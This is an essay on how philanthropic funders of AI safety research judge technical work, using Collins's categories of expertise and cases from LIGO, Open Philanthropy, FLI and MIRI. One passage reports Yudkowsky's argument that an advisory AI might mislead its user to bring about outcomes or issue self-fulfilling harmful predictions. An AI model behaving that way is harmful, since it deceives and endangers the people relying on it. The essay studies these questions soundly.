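# Referred expertise among philanthropic funders of AI safety research

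## What Collins means by referred expertise

Philanthropic funders of AI safety research regularly have to decide whether to pay for technical work they could not do themselves. AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, and it ranges from experiments on language models to pure mathematics. Private donors and foundations have supported it since the early 2010s. One is Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. At these organisations, a grantmaker investigates possible grants and recommends some of them, and the donor or a senior colleague usually makes the final decision. Much of what a grantmaker assesses is in the form of a research agenda, which is a set of linked problems that a group proposes to work on, with an argument for why solving them would make AI safer.

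Directors of large physics projects face a similar difficulty, and they bring to it what the sociologist Harry Collins, of Cardiff University, calls referred expertise. This is expertise that a person gained in one field and uses to judge or manage work in another. Collins developed the idea with several co-authors as part of a larger classification of expertise, and its meaning depends on the neighbouring terms.

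### Kinds of expertise

Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a field and add to it. A physicist who can build and improve gravitational-wave detectors has contributory expertise in gravitational-wave physics.

Interactional expertise is fluency in a field's technical language, gained through long conversation with its practitioners, without the ability to do their work. Collins's standard example is himself. He spent some thirty years studying the search for gravitational waves as a sociologist, although he had not studied physics past A-level, the English school-leaving examination. Crease (2007), in *Experts*, describes a lunch at which Collins noticed that he was conversing seamlessly with the physicists. "They are never going to give me a job," Collins told Crease, but a listener would have had trouble telling that he was the outsider.

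In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) make the strong claim that someone who cannot practise a trade can gain this fluency through talk alone, and come to understand the trade well enough to make technical judgements as good as a practitioner's. They test the claim with the imitation game, in which judges question a member of a group and someone pretending to be one, and try to tell them apart. After nearly ten years among gravitational-wave physicists, Collins passed as one. The conditions were generous, since the judges could not ask mathematical or personal questions and the organisers edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style. The result is good evidence that he could talk as physicists do, but no evidence that he could have found an error in a calculation.

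Collins and Evans also set a lower limit on interactional expertise. In 1996 the physicist Joseph Weber published a paper linking his early claimed detections of gravitational waves with bursts of gamma rays, and the specialists ignored it. Somebody who had only read the literature would not have known to do the same. Interactional expertise includes knowing which papers to ignore, so Collins and Evans do not think a person can acquire it through reading or classroom teaching. They ask instead how long the person has spent in the specialists' own conversation. They allow for degrees, from the year or two of ordinary fieldwork, through Collins's own ten years of fairly intense exposure, to the lifelong immersion of blind people in the talk of the sighted.

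Meta-expertise is the ability to judge experts. *Expertise revisited II* (Collins, Evans and Weinel, 2016) gives the example of people living near the Sellafield nuclear plant in the north of England. The residents didn't need to understand nuclear physics to distrust official reassurances, which they did because they knew the same institution had been less than open before.

Collins and Evans first classed referred expertise as a meta-expertise in their 2007 book *Rethinking Expertise*. A reader's notes on the book, *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises*, define it as "the indirect application of domain-specific contributory expertise from one domain within another" and give the example of a physicist who runs a telescope project.

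### Managers of large physics projects

Collins and Sanders (2007), in *They give you the keys and say 'drive it!'*, discuss the idea through interviews with two directors of large scientific projects. New directors have to make technical decisions about sciences in which they have never done research, and the scientists who do that research have to accept and respect those decisions. Collins and Sanders argue that directors do this by using interactional and referred expertise, and suggest that the same analysis might apply to management in general.

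Gary Sanders, the second author, had first-hand experience of the problem, because he had managed two large projects outside the subject he trained in. He was project manager of LIGO, the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory, which looks for gravitational waves by comparing beams of laser light that have travelled along two long arms. He then managed the Thirty Meter Telescope from its beginning in 2004 until he retired at the start of 2021, according to Caltech's *Gary Sanders Retires from Managing Thirty Meter Telescope*. *Gary H. Sanders* (Cohen, 1998), an oral-history interview for the Caltech Archives, records that he took a doctorate in high-energy physics at MIT and then spent years on experiments at particle accelerators in Hamburg, Illinois, New Mexico and New York. In the early 1990s he was project manager of a $500 million detector for the Superconducting Super Collider,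 a giant accelerator in Texas that Congress cancelled in 1993. Barry Barish, another particle physicist and one of the leaders of that detector, took over LIGO in 1994 and asked Sanders to join him.

Much of what Sanders says he carried over is skill in planning. In the late 1980s he proposed a $40 million neutrino experiment to the US Department of Energy. The department sent a team that spent several days reviewing the science, technology, cost and schedule, and could replace his cost estimate with its own. He and Barish went through a similar review of the Super Collider detector, after Sanders and two younger physicists had cut the cost of its design from $750 million to $500 million. Sanders also concluded that patrons who supply hundreds of millions of dollars will expect to see what is going on. He thought that the detector's original leader and Barish's predecessor at LIGO had both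 lost their positions because they could not bear the scrutiny.

When Sanders and Barish looked LIGO over, they concluded that it would be technically easier to build and easier to manage than the Super Collider detector they had just lost. Sanders did consider some of the physics new. LIGO was pushing towards the quantum limit of measurement, and in places it aimed past the physics limits that the Super Collider team had tried to reach.

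Barish has described bringing something more technical from particle physics. He told CERN Courier in *Success in scientific management* (2020) that LIGO was planning to use a gas laser when he arrived, but he was convinced that solid-state lasers had the better future. The most promising ones emitted infrared light, which is invisible. People who worked with interferometers were used to lining up mirrors by eye, using green beams on a laboratory bench. Particle physicists never see their beams, so the infrared did not trouble him. He then brought in specialists from Hannover, Adelaide and Stanford, who formed the core of LIGO's laser group. His experience in particle physics made infrared lasers acceptable to him, and people with contributory expertise in lasers did the technical work. Yet when the interviewer asked about the Super Collider in particular, Barish said it had helped him with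 the politics and not with the technical side.

All of this is recollection by two men whose project succeeded, so it can't show whether an insider would have chosen worse. The same interviews also suggest that expertise in a field can lead someone to pass up important work. After his doctorate, Sanders turned down an invitation from his supervisor, Samuel Ting, to work on a follow-up experiment because he thought it "just the same old thing". The experiment won Ting a Nobel Prize. Cohen reminded him that Barish had left work at the Stanford accelerator out of boredom, and that work also led to a Nobel Prize. Sanders and Barish were both judging work in the field they knew best. Sanders still maintained that the experiment had been derivative and that he was right to say so. That may be true, but a funder would have wanted to back the experiment.

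### The division of 2016

By 2016 Collins had concluded that the single term covered two abilities. Collins and colleagues call the first technical referred expertise, in which a person applies specialist knowledge from one field in another, such as using high-energy physics in gravitational-wave physics. This works only if the person also has interactional expertise in the new field, because the old knowledge has to fit together with the new. When Barish chose a laser for LIGO, his ease with invisible beams was useful only because he also understood what an interferometer requires of its laser.

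They call the other ability referred discrimination. It consists of judgements from experience elsewhere that are general enough to need no such fitting together. Their example is a manager who has learned that scientists championing an approach tend to declare, stridently, that rival ideas will not work while their own is simple and ready to use. A skilled manager knows when to discount such talk in a new field and when not to. An episode from Sanders's career comes close to a pure case of referred discrimination, although Collins and colleagues do not discuss it. In 1994 Sanders worked at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory, and its director had him lead some twenty-five people, including doctors, physiologists and ethicists, in finding out what human radiation experiments the laboratory had carried out during the Second World War. He told Cohen, "I don't know anything about biology, but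 we organized this thing."

Some of what Sanders brought to LIGO may fall outside both terms. Collins and colleagues class straightforward management, including accountancy and decisions about how to spend money, among the supporting services a laboratory needs that require no understanding of its science. On that reading, a foundation officer who competently checks budgets and timetables is not using referred expertise.

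The authors are less sure how to classify managers. They regard peer reviewers and committee members as mainly interactional experts who nevertheless contribute to technical work, but in a footnote they leave managers out of this discussion as "a more complicated case". Collins and Evans had also left open whether a project manager is a purely interactional expert or a contributory expert drawing on referred expertise, and added that it did not seem to matter very much. It matters a good deal for a funder, because someone with only interactional expertise got all their technical understanding from the people whose proposals they are now judging, whereas someone with a home field, a field in which they have done technical work, can also draw on that experience.

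*Trading zones revisited* (Collins, Evans and Gorman, 2017) compares ways in which separate technical communities can work together. In its referred expertise model, a person learns a trade in one group, then joins another and picks up its language, as astrophysicists did when they joined the gravitational-wave community. An ambassador spends time with another group, then returns to the home group able to say how the other group's members would think. A third arrangement is to buy a specified product, such as a seismometer installed at a given place, from a supplier who need not know what it is for.

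Collins and his colleagues hired a software firm to write the program for their imitation games, expecting it to adjust as it came to understand the research. This was a mistake. The firm did only what they had specified in advance and charged for every change, so they employed a programmer, who became part of the team. They advise absorbing expertise rather than buying it when nobody can fully specify at the outset what is needed. A foundation that commissions an outside review of a research agenda runs the same risk, because it has to know beforehand what to ask the reviewer.

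### Fluency and the right to decide

Does learning a field's language thoroughly entitle an outsider to a say in its technical decisions? Collins had reason to consider this in 2000, when he argued heatedly with Barish about noise, the stray disturbances that can hide a gravitational wave. Collins and Evans reprint part of the transcript.

LIGO's physicists had a prototype with arms 40 metres long, and the full-sized detectors were to have arms of 4 kilometres. Collins, relying on the arguments of a disaffected LIGO scientist named Bob Spero, held that Barish had not learned enough about noise from the prototype to build the large detectors with confidence. Barish replied that the prototype could already register a displacement of about 10⁻¹⁹ metres, and that arms a hundred times as long would improve this a hundredfold. Dividing 10⁻¹⁹ by 100 gives 10⁻²¹, the figure LIGO's design called for.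 He reasoned that if the extra length provided all the remaining improvement, no unknown source of noise could spoil the result.

Collins then asked whether the prototype had been using power recycling, which the large detectors would need to fill their longer arms with enough light. Barish said it had not. Collins asked whether some noise might depend on power recycling. "Of course," said Barish, but he called this technical noise, which was boring and laborious to remove and not a fundamental obstacle.

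Collins, an outsider with no training in physics, had found the gap between "we only have to scale it up" and what LIGO was going to do. He nevertheless concluded that the decision was not his to make. Barish held the post, would act on his own judgement and would have to take responsibility if he was wrong, whereas, in Collins's words, "nothing turns on what I think". Collins and Evans insist that the reason is sociological, and they are willing to grant, for the sake of argument, that Collins performed creditably. Training alone does not explain the difference, because Barish had come to gravitational waves from another branch of physics.

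Collins imagined an exception in which gravitational waves combined with living near power lines caused cancer. He wrote that people with interactional expertise might then deserve more influence than they have in a science without public consequences. Physicists would not need to change their estimate of whether strong waves exist, but somebody would have to ask how much doubt is tolerable when lives depend on the answer. AI safety is closer to this invented case than to real gravitational-wave physics. Even in such a case, Collins and Evans require interactional expertise and do not accept concern for the public as a substitute.

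### From project managers to grantmakers

These definitions yield three tests to apply to any grantmaker who passes judgement on technical work:

1. Does the grantmaker have a home field?
2. Is the home field close enough to the target field for its lessons to hold there?
3. Has the grantmaker learned the target field's language?

A grantmaker without a home field has no expertise to refer. They can still become an ambassador in the sense of the 2017 paper, or rely on general skill in judging people. David Berley, LIGO's program officer at the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US government agency that funded it, did have a home field. He had worked in high-energy physics and was collaborating on an experiment with Sanders at the time. Sanders told Cohen that this was why he could believe Berley's assurances about the agency's support. Their shared background helped the manager judge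 the funder, but it also meant that funder and grantee came from the same small community.

Closeness is the hardest of the three to establish, and it can vary between proposals that the same funder reviews. Experience training neural networks probably helps a funder judge an experiment on a language model, but it may help much less with agent foundations, which is mathematical research on how an ideal agent should reason and decide.

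The checks that Collins and Evans propose for interactional expertise can be used to test whether a grantmaker knows the field's language. One can ask how much time the grantmaker has spent talking with the field's researchers, and whether the grantmaker knows without being told which papers those researchers disregard. Collins and Evans hold that nobody could assess grant applications without interactional expertise. How well reviewers with this expertise do outside their own specialty is a separate question for studies of peer review.

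Funders differ from project managers in two ways that limit the comparison. First, a manager directs the daily work. Sanders was line supervisor of everybody who worked on the Super Collider detector at the Texas laboratory and had authority over the budget, and Barish could move people out and change the laser at LIGO. A foundation's main instrument is money, which can be a blunt one. Before Barish took over, for example, the NSF had told Congress not to give Caltech $35 million for LIGO that year. Second, a manager soon sees how a mistaken technical judgement affects the apparatus, and one who arrives with a thin grasp of the field's language learns more of it every day. A foundation usually sees only a proposal, some reports and then a request for renewal.

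The other difference is that alignment, the part of AI safety research that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, has no agreed test of success. LIGO existed to detect gravitational waves, and everyone involved could agree on what a detection would be. Barish told CERN Courier that it took more than twenty years from the 1994 funding, so LIGO's patrons also went a long time with little science to show for their money, but they could watch a noise curve in the meantime. Alignment researchers disagree about which results would count as progress towards safe advanced systems. A grantmaker's referred expertise may therefore go uncorrected for years, and the grantmaker may have no way to find out whether it was any good.

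Collins and colleagues separate the technical phase of a decision, which is about what is true, from the political phase, which is about preferences and priorities. They list funders and philanthropists in the political phase, under the heading "resourcing". That fits a donor who chooses AI safety over malaria nets, but it fits less well when a grantmaker decides that one research agenda is sounder than another. A single grant recommendation usually contains both kinds of judgement.

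The distinction affects how decisions can be delegated. Anybody may appoint a proxy in politics, but an expert can delegate only to someone equally expert. A donor can therefore properly leave the choice of priorities to a grantmaker, but a grantmaker who leaves the technical verdict to an advisor is relying on the advisor's expertise and adding none. Collins and colleagues allow decision-makers to reject expert advice as long as they don't misrepresent how far the experts agree. A foundation that overrules its advisors could reasonably be held to the same standard.

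### Which field is the target?

Some sociologists found the classification elitist and undemocratic, Crease reports, because it reserves technical questions for people with the relevant expertise. That complaint has more force against governments than against private foundations, which nobody elects. The reviewer of *Rethinking Expertise* for *American Scientist* (2008) raised a difficulty that bears directly on funders. The reviewer argued that the classification makes sense when one specialty is unquestionably relevant to the problem, but applies much less well when several specialties are in contention. A juror or official making a decision cannot use it to determine which fields are relevant, which experts to trust or how much interactional expertise would be enough.

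AI safety is a contested problem of this sort. Machine-learning researchers, mathematicians and philosophers have all claimed that their own methods are the ones it needs. The second and third tests above can be applied only once someone has said what the target field is.

Collins and Evans can partly answer the question of how much is enough, since their 2015 paper gives the limits the reviewer missed. To address the question of which field, Collins and colleagues later added a step they call technical formulation, in which people work out what kinds of expertise a problem calls for. Their example is the aftermath of the 1986 Chernobyl accident, when radioactive fallout reached sheep pastures in Cumbria. Government scientists treated the problem as one of isotopes, soils and vegetation, and so left out the farmers, who knew how sheep graze on those hills. If they had formulated it as the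 ecology of sheep farming on radioactive pasture, the farmers would have counted as experts.

Collins and colleagues concede that laypeople and politicians often formulate a problem wrongly, and that experts sometimes do too. They would give the task to a mixed panel of contributory experts and social scientists, chosen for their ability to look at both the technical and the social side of a problem. The reviewer's difficulty remains, because somebody still has to choose the panel, and choosing contributory experts "from within the target domain" assumes that the domain has already been identified. In a foundation, this choice tends to be informal. A grantmaker who sends a proposal about the mathematics of ideal agents to three machine-learning researchers for comment has already decided that it is a machine-learning problem.

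## Generalists and their first technical advisors, 2012 to 2015

Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors. Holden Karnofsky, who had worked at a hedge fund, founded GiveWell with Elie Hassenfeld in 2007. People repeatedly asked them about the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), a small nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) advised against giving it money. He objected to its technical argument and its record as an organisation, and the two objections required different kinds of knowledge.

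### Tools and agents

The institute expected an AI far more intelligent than people to act to maximise a utility function, a rule for scoring possible outcomes. It wanted to develop the theory needed to write one that would be safe for humans. Karnofsky replied that such a system need not act at all. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the driver to use or ignore.

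Karnofsky distinguished between two kinds of software, tools and agents. Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. A tool then shows the user the calculation, whereas an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky believed that programmers could separate the calculation from the action in nearly all modern software, and he expected the same of a very intelligent system. People could then use the tool to test a utility function before building an agent around it, which might make the institute's earlier theory unnecessary.

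He also thought an agent would probably be disastrous even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument for its safety. He put the chance of a bad outcome above 90 per cent, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first.

Karnofsky had never worked in AI, and his examples of tools were well-known products such as Google Search and Siri. He had read most of the Sequences, a long series of essays on rationality by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, and had talked at length with the institute's supporters. By Collins's standard, this gave him some fluency in the institute's language but little in that of AI researchers. In Open Philanthropy's 2016 *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he recalled that he had at first felt unqualified to judge. He grew more confident when no supporter could give him a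 good answer about tools and when friends in technical fields often found the idea intuitive, though this was a small, informal poll.

### The organisation

Most of Karnofsky's other complaints required no knowledge of AI and concerned problems that an experienced charity evaluator is well placed to notice. The institute published little, had set itself few measurable goals, and spent much of its time on activities such as rationality training. In 2009 it lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget. He also thought its staff tended to attribute disagreement to other people's inferior rationality instead of re-examining their own arguments.

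Karnofsky also complained that the institute lacked impressive endorsements, which he considered the most important fact about it. He supposed that the relevant experts had strong counterarguments but weren't bothering to make them. His best guess was that these counterarguments had to do with tools and agents. He was using a judgement about people to settle a technical question that he did not feel able to settle directly.

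### The institute's replies

The institute conceded much of the organisational criticism. Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director since November 2011, read a draft and told Karnofsky that his complaints were either correct or unanswered in the institute's published writing. He listed recent improvements, including a strategic plan, a donor database and regular checks on the bank accounts. He wrote that several of them came straight out of *Nonprofit Kit For Dummies*, and that lack of money was not what had kept the institute from making them sooner.

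Yudkowsky answered the tool argument in June 2012. He accepted that a planning system which only gave advice might turn out to be the best design, but he denied that it would be simple or obviously safe. Somebody has to specify how the program selects what to tell its user. If it is designed to make predictions that come true, it might tell a sick person that death is unavoidable, and the patient might then commit suicide, making the prediction true. If it is designed to produce good outcomes, it might mislead the user to bring them about. A user may also be unable to check the advice, as when a chess program bases a move on a search through billions of positions.

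He added that plenty of ordinary software does act without asking. A car adjusts its own fuel mixture, and trading programs place orders faster than anybody could approve them. He concluded that comparing the safety of AI designs takes specialised skill, built up over years, and that the institute existed to employ people who had it. This may well have been true, but it was of limited use to a funder, who would have had to accept the institute's claim to expertise in order to assess it.

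### How the advisors came in

Karnofsky was already consulting researchers. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was among the nine people he thanked for comments on his 2012 draft. On 27 October 2013, Karnofsky brought Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, and Jacob Steinhardt, a computer science graduate student there, to a meeting with Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser. According to the transcript from MIRI (2014), Karnofsky opened by saying that the three of them often talked about how bad MIRI's strategy seemed.

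Karnofsky, Steinhardt and Amodei divided the work in a way that later became familiar. Karnofsky asked whether MIRI should be building its own safe AI, whether its technical problems were likely to be useful to anyone, and whether it was attracting the right people. Steinhardt and Amodei raised the technical objections. Amodei, for example, told Yudkowsky to suppose that Google had built a good general vision system with statistical methods, so that nobody could say exactly what was going on inside it. He asked whether it would be unsafe to use that system as a component of a safe AI. Yudkowsky said he would basically be happy with it as long as the component made no decisions about policy, so the two largely agreed on this case despite their broad disagreement about safety.

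Steinhardt thought that statistical tests could be very robust, but Yudkowsky trusted them only while conditions stayed the same. If a thousand draws from a barrel have gone well, the next draw from that barrel is probably safe, but a superintelligent system would meet conditions that no test had included.

MIRI (2014) also published a summary of twelve disagreements from the meeting and named who held each view. Six are about how AI systems would work or develop, and for these the summary lists only Steinhardt, Amodei or both on Karnofsky's side. It lists Karnofsky himself on five others, three of which concern academics and how easily people rally to a cause. Steinhardt wrote the first draft of the summary, so the attributions partly reflect his view of who had argued what.

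The advisors' views were close to Karnofsky's published ones on two points. They thought a system that only answered questions was relatively plausible, and that examining its internal state should not be too hard. Karnofsky later became much less sure of both. Consulting two technically trained advisors therefore did not keep him from holding opinions he came to regard as mistaken, perhaps because he had chosen people who already shared his doubts about MIRI.

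It is unclear when these conversations became a formal role. Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes both men as science advisors when it lists the 2013 meeting. By August 2015 Open Philanthropy was calling Amodei one of its technical advisors and paying at least one scientific advisor.

### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) explained how he went from sceptic to advocate of work on AI risk. The change began when he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked in machine learning. He learned from them that most of their colleagues either had no interest in MIRI's questions or avoided them for fear of looking unserious, and did not necessarily have reasons for dismissing the risk.

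Karnofsky thought that the message of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* was very similar to MIRI's, and he would have predicted that AI researchers would ignore or ridicule it. Instead the book got a good deal of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that aligning an AI's values with people's was a real problem. Karnofsky didn't find the published criticisms compelling, and he saw no AI researcher use his argument about tools. Reports from a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 finally convinced him that the experts had no strong unpublished counterarguments.

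Physicists ignored Joseph Weber's 1996 paper for good reason. Most AI researchers were silent because they had not thought about the question, but Karnofsky had assumed that they, too, had good reason. He could tell the difference only after he had spent time among people in the field, roughly as Collins and Evans would predict.

Karnofsky also gave a technical reason for changing his mind. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, and he came to think this might make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks, made it look extremely hard to see how a system reached its conclusions. But he said the most important change was in how he understood the experts' lack of interest. MIRI had also become better organised, which answered some of his other complaints.

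Karnofsky concluded that no existing field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on risks from advanced AI. He decided to give less weight to a lack of endorsements and more to arguments that had attracted serious attention among effective altruists, a community devoted to doing as much good as possible. Endorsements and attention are both indirect signs of technical merit. He counted himself a member of the community and shared a house with Nick Beckstead, a colleague with much stronger ties to it, but he thought his social circle had played only a minor part in changing his mind. He was not certain that the change was right.

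### The 2015 call for proposals

Open Philanthropy first judged AI safety research on a large scale through a programme run by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a volunteer organisation. After FLI held the Puerto Rico conference, Elon Musk gave it $10 million for research. FLI issued a public request for proposals describing the kinds of work it wanted to fund, and planned to award about $6 million in the first wave. Nearly 300 applicants responded.

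GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) reports that Howie Lempel, Open Philanthropy's program officer for global catastrophic risks, read the first-round applications with Amodei's help, and that other staff looked at some of them. They decided that $6 million would leave a number of promising proposals unfunded. In about May, they told FLI that they planned to recommend at least $1 million more.

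The prospect of this money also gave Open Philanthropy a say in the selection, as it had hoped. Amodei joined the review panel and argued for 11 proposals to advance to the second round. Ten did, and *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) records Open Philanthropy's impression that they would not have advanced without him. Four of the ten eventually won grants. Amodei was therefore helping to choose which projects to support, as well as advising Open Philanthropy.

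Open Philanthropy's representatives attended the panel's final meeting in late June and focused on the proposals that extra money would affect. They settled on $1,186,000, enough to fund all the proposals the panel considered strongest. FLI funded 37 projects, about eight of which had been below the funding cutoff before the money was added. The projects included work by Russell on learning human values and a MIRI project on superintelligent systems, as well as studies of economics and autonomous weapons.

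FLI, which was asking Open Philanthropy for money, had polled its reviewers and passed on an estimate of how many first-round proposals were of high quality. Open Philanthropy could check this estimate by reading the applications. GiveWell reported that the proposals were good overall but that significantly fewer were very strong than the estimate had implied. A funder unable to assess the proposals would have had to rely on FLI's estimate.

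Lempel's clearest contribution was helping to restructure budgets. Musk's gift had to go out in three equal yearly parts, so FLI could not spend all of it if it backed projects lasting only one or two years. Open Philanthropy thought the restructuring had preserved some value across about ten projects. Lempel also passed on complaints that the technical advisors had heard from applicants, including confusion about universities' overhead costs.

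FLI had told finalists that requests below $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and several considered withdrawing because so little money hardly justified the effort. Some applicants from leading institutions with strong proposals withdrew between the rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that this partly explained why few of the funded projects dealt with deep learning, the subject that had helped to change Karnofsky's mind. It resolved that in future competitions people from the relevant academic field would comment on the process and on letters to applicants before they were sent.

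### The review two years later

By April 2017 the projects had been running for about a year and a half. Open Philanthropy had looked at first-year reports from the eight that had been below the line, and thought six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. It judged four of the 37 particularly likely to help the field grow, and nine others promising enough that it might have funded them itself. It had low confidence in these opinions because nobody had evaluated the projects in depth.

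The review was also not independent. Its main judges were Lempel and Daniel Dewey, who had helped FLI run the competition and had since become Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI risk. Both thought Amodei's presence had probably been beneficial, citing the four proposals that he had helped through the first round and that later won grants. This is weak evidence, because Amodei was on the panel that approved them and a grant does not prove that the research was useful. Lempel believed Open Philanthropy's involvement had been worth the money but was less sure it had been worth his time.

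The most important lesson concerned relabelling, in which researchers describe a project as AI safety and then carry on with work they would have done anyway. Open Philanthropy had become more worried about this. A grantmaker can't easily detect relabelling from the proposal, which may be competent. It helps to know what the applicant's group was already doing and which problems its members consider unsolved.

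The other lessons were more administrative. Open Philanthropy was surprised that the average project cost around $60,000 a year, less than it would expect to pay for one graduate student. It also found that grantees would have preferred true multi-year grants to a series of one-year payments, because they needed to plan and hire.

### Neither generalist had a home field

In these years Karnofsky relied on meta-expertise, chiefly his reading of what AI experts thought and why, rather than on referred expertise. He came from finance and charity evaluation and had no technical home field, so he fails the first of the three tests, and the question of how close such a field was to AI safety doesn't arise. He became more fluent in the language of AI researchers, and by 2015 he had been meeting machine-learning researchers for about two years. But he was running an organisation at the same time,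 and Collins and Evans have sustained fieldwork in mind when they describe such fluency. He was also becoming something like an ambassador, who could tell his colleagues how AI researchers thought.

Karnofsky's criticisms of the institute resemble referred discrimination. However, he learned his caution by evaluating charities, whereas a project manager acquires referred discrimination by working on technical projects.

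The same conclusion probably holds for Lempel, though there is less evidence. Neither the 2015 account nor the 2017 review mentions him doing technical research, and his post covered global catastrophic risks in general. His work on budgets and communications was mostly straightforward management, which Collins and colleagues do not count as referred expertise. Amodei advised him on the technical merit of proposals.

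Amodei is the closest example of referred expertise. In 2013 he was a biophysicist assessing arguments about AI, and he framed his question about Google's vision system by comparing it with the human cortex. Steinhardt was a computer scientist, so he was judging work closer to his own. He also benefited from the 2015 grant, which helped pay for a workshop he ran at a machine-learning conference in 2016.

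## The 2016 review of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

By 2016 Karnofsky agreed with MIRI that advanced AI could be dangerous, but he still doubted that MIRI's research would make it less so. MIRI had turned to full-time technical research in 2013 and was operating on about $2 million a year. Open Philanthropy considered recommending about $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It found MIRI's work especially hard to evaluate because MIRI was outside mainstream academia, the problems it studied often belonged to no academic subfield, and few people clearly had the background to judge its results.

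Open Philanthropy commissioned technical reviews and published many of them. Nick Beckstead, the program officer for scientific research, led the investigation and made the final judgements with two other staff members, Dewey and Karnofsky.

### Agent foundations

MIRI's main research agenda was agent foundations, its mathematical work on ideal agents. In a public question session, MIRI (2016) listed five open problems:

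- how to reason well about logical facts that one has not yet worked out
- how to find the best decision, given a model of the world and a utility function
- how to learn about an environment from inside it
- how to identify the things in the world that a goal refers to
- how to reason about the behaviour of a smarter reasoner

The first of these is called logical uncertainty, and one of the outside reviewers explained it by asking for the probability that the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π is 7. Nobody knows the digit, so one in ten seems a sensible answer. Yet the definition of π already fixes the digit. If a reasoner's probabilities have to respect every logical relation between statements, then "the digit is 7" must have probability 1 if it follows from the definition and 0 if it contradicts it. Standard probability theory deals with uncertainty that comes from missing information, but here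 only the calculation is missing.

MIRI wanted a theory that would allow the answer of one in ten but still constrain the probabilities a reasoner could assign. The probabilities should be consistent with the logical relations the reasoner knows about. For example, the ten possible digits exclude one another, so their probabilities should not add up to more than 1. The probabilities should also reflect observed patterns. Someone who has seen many digits of π should be as confident that a distant digit is 3 as that it is 5, even without a proof that the digits are evenly spread.

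Scott Garrabrant and three colleagues addressed the logical requirement in *Inductive Coherence*. They described a program that takes a statement and a number n, which represents how much computation is allowed, and returns a provisional probability for the statement. As n grows, the probabilities approach those of an ideal distribution that respects all logical relations and that no program can compute directly. They also required the probabilities to converge along certain lists of statements in which each statement implies the next. They proved that such a program exists, but its running time grows as a double exponential in n, which makes it too slow to use in practice.

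In *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, Garrabrant, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor studied how to learn patterns in the results of computations. A learner predicts a series of results, which arrive after longer and longer delays. If the nth result takes about exp(n) steps to arrive, the learner has seen only about log T results by time T, and no method can reliably keep up with the best predictor available. They therefore assumed that one of the available predictors already makes the best possible use of the evidence, and gave an algorithm whose predictions eventually match that predictor's.

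Another paper, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was about reflection, or reasoning about one's own reasoning. A program might install a new version of itself only after checking a proof that the new version is safe. The new version will treat its own successor the same way, so the first program needs a basis for accepting what the new version proves. Gödel's incompleteness theorems are an obstacle, because a sufficiently strong consistent logical system cannot prove its own consistency. Fallenstein and Kumar got round this by giving each version slightly stronger assumptions than the one after it. The assumptions concern inaccessible cardinals, which are extremely large infinite sets. If the inner system can prove a statement by assuming that n of them exist, the outer system can accept the statement as true by assuming that n + 1 exist. With enough of them, the method works for a chain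 of successors of any chosen length. Fallenstein and Kumar built a working version in HOL, a logic for computer-checked proofs.

Soares, then MIRI's executive director, explained in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016) that he used logic because mathematicians already have good tools for stating claims such as "this program outputs 7". He did not expect anyone to build advanced AI out of logic, but he did expect any very capable AI to face questions it could not fully work out. He doubted that people could make such a system safe without a principled understanding of how it reasoned. To choose problems, MIRI's researchers mostly asked how they would design a safe AI if they had a computer the size of Jupiter, rather than imagining a particular disaster. They then worked on whatever they would not know how to do even with that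 much computing power.

### The design of the review

MIRI sent Open Philanthropy five papers or results it considered particularly noteworthy from the previous 18 months. These were the three papers above, an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy called *Optimal Predictors*, and a new result on logical induction that MIRI had not yet written up. At Open Philanthropy's request, MIRI favoured work by newer staff, so that the reviewers could judge what one more hire would be likely to contribute. This also excluded older work that MIRI might have done with Paul Christiano, who was now one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors.

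The other advisors were Steinhardt, Amodei and Christopher Olah, a researcher at Google Brain. Two of the four advisors reviewed each of the four written papers in detail. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and one graduate student as outside reviewers. It had particular trouble finding anyone with the right background for the paper on HOL, and settled for one outside reviewer. MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep logical induction confidential, so no outsider reviewed that result. Dewey and Christiano heard a presentation on it and wrote reviews.

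In an email that Soares later published, Beckstead divided the work between outside reviewers and advisors. The reviewers were to say whether the arguments were reasonable, whether the results were new, how hard the results were to get, and how much they improved the understanding of reasoning with limited deduction. Beckstead expressly did not want them to judge whether the work would reduce the risk from AI. The advisors were to say how much progress the results made on MIRI's agenda, leaving aside their opinion of the agenda, and then how much additional results of the same kind would help with AI risk.

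Both groups therefore assessed progress, while the advisors and Open Philanthropy's own staff judged relevance. This was a reasonable way to use outsiders who knew logic or learning theory but might never have thought about AI safety. But it left the judgement of relevance to people with an agenda of their own. MIRI (2016) pointed out that all four advisors had recently co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which proposed safety problems for researchers to study in machine-learning systems. The field was so small that Open Philanthropy could hardly have found knowledgeable advisors who had no views on what the field should be doing.

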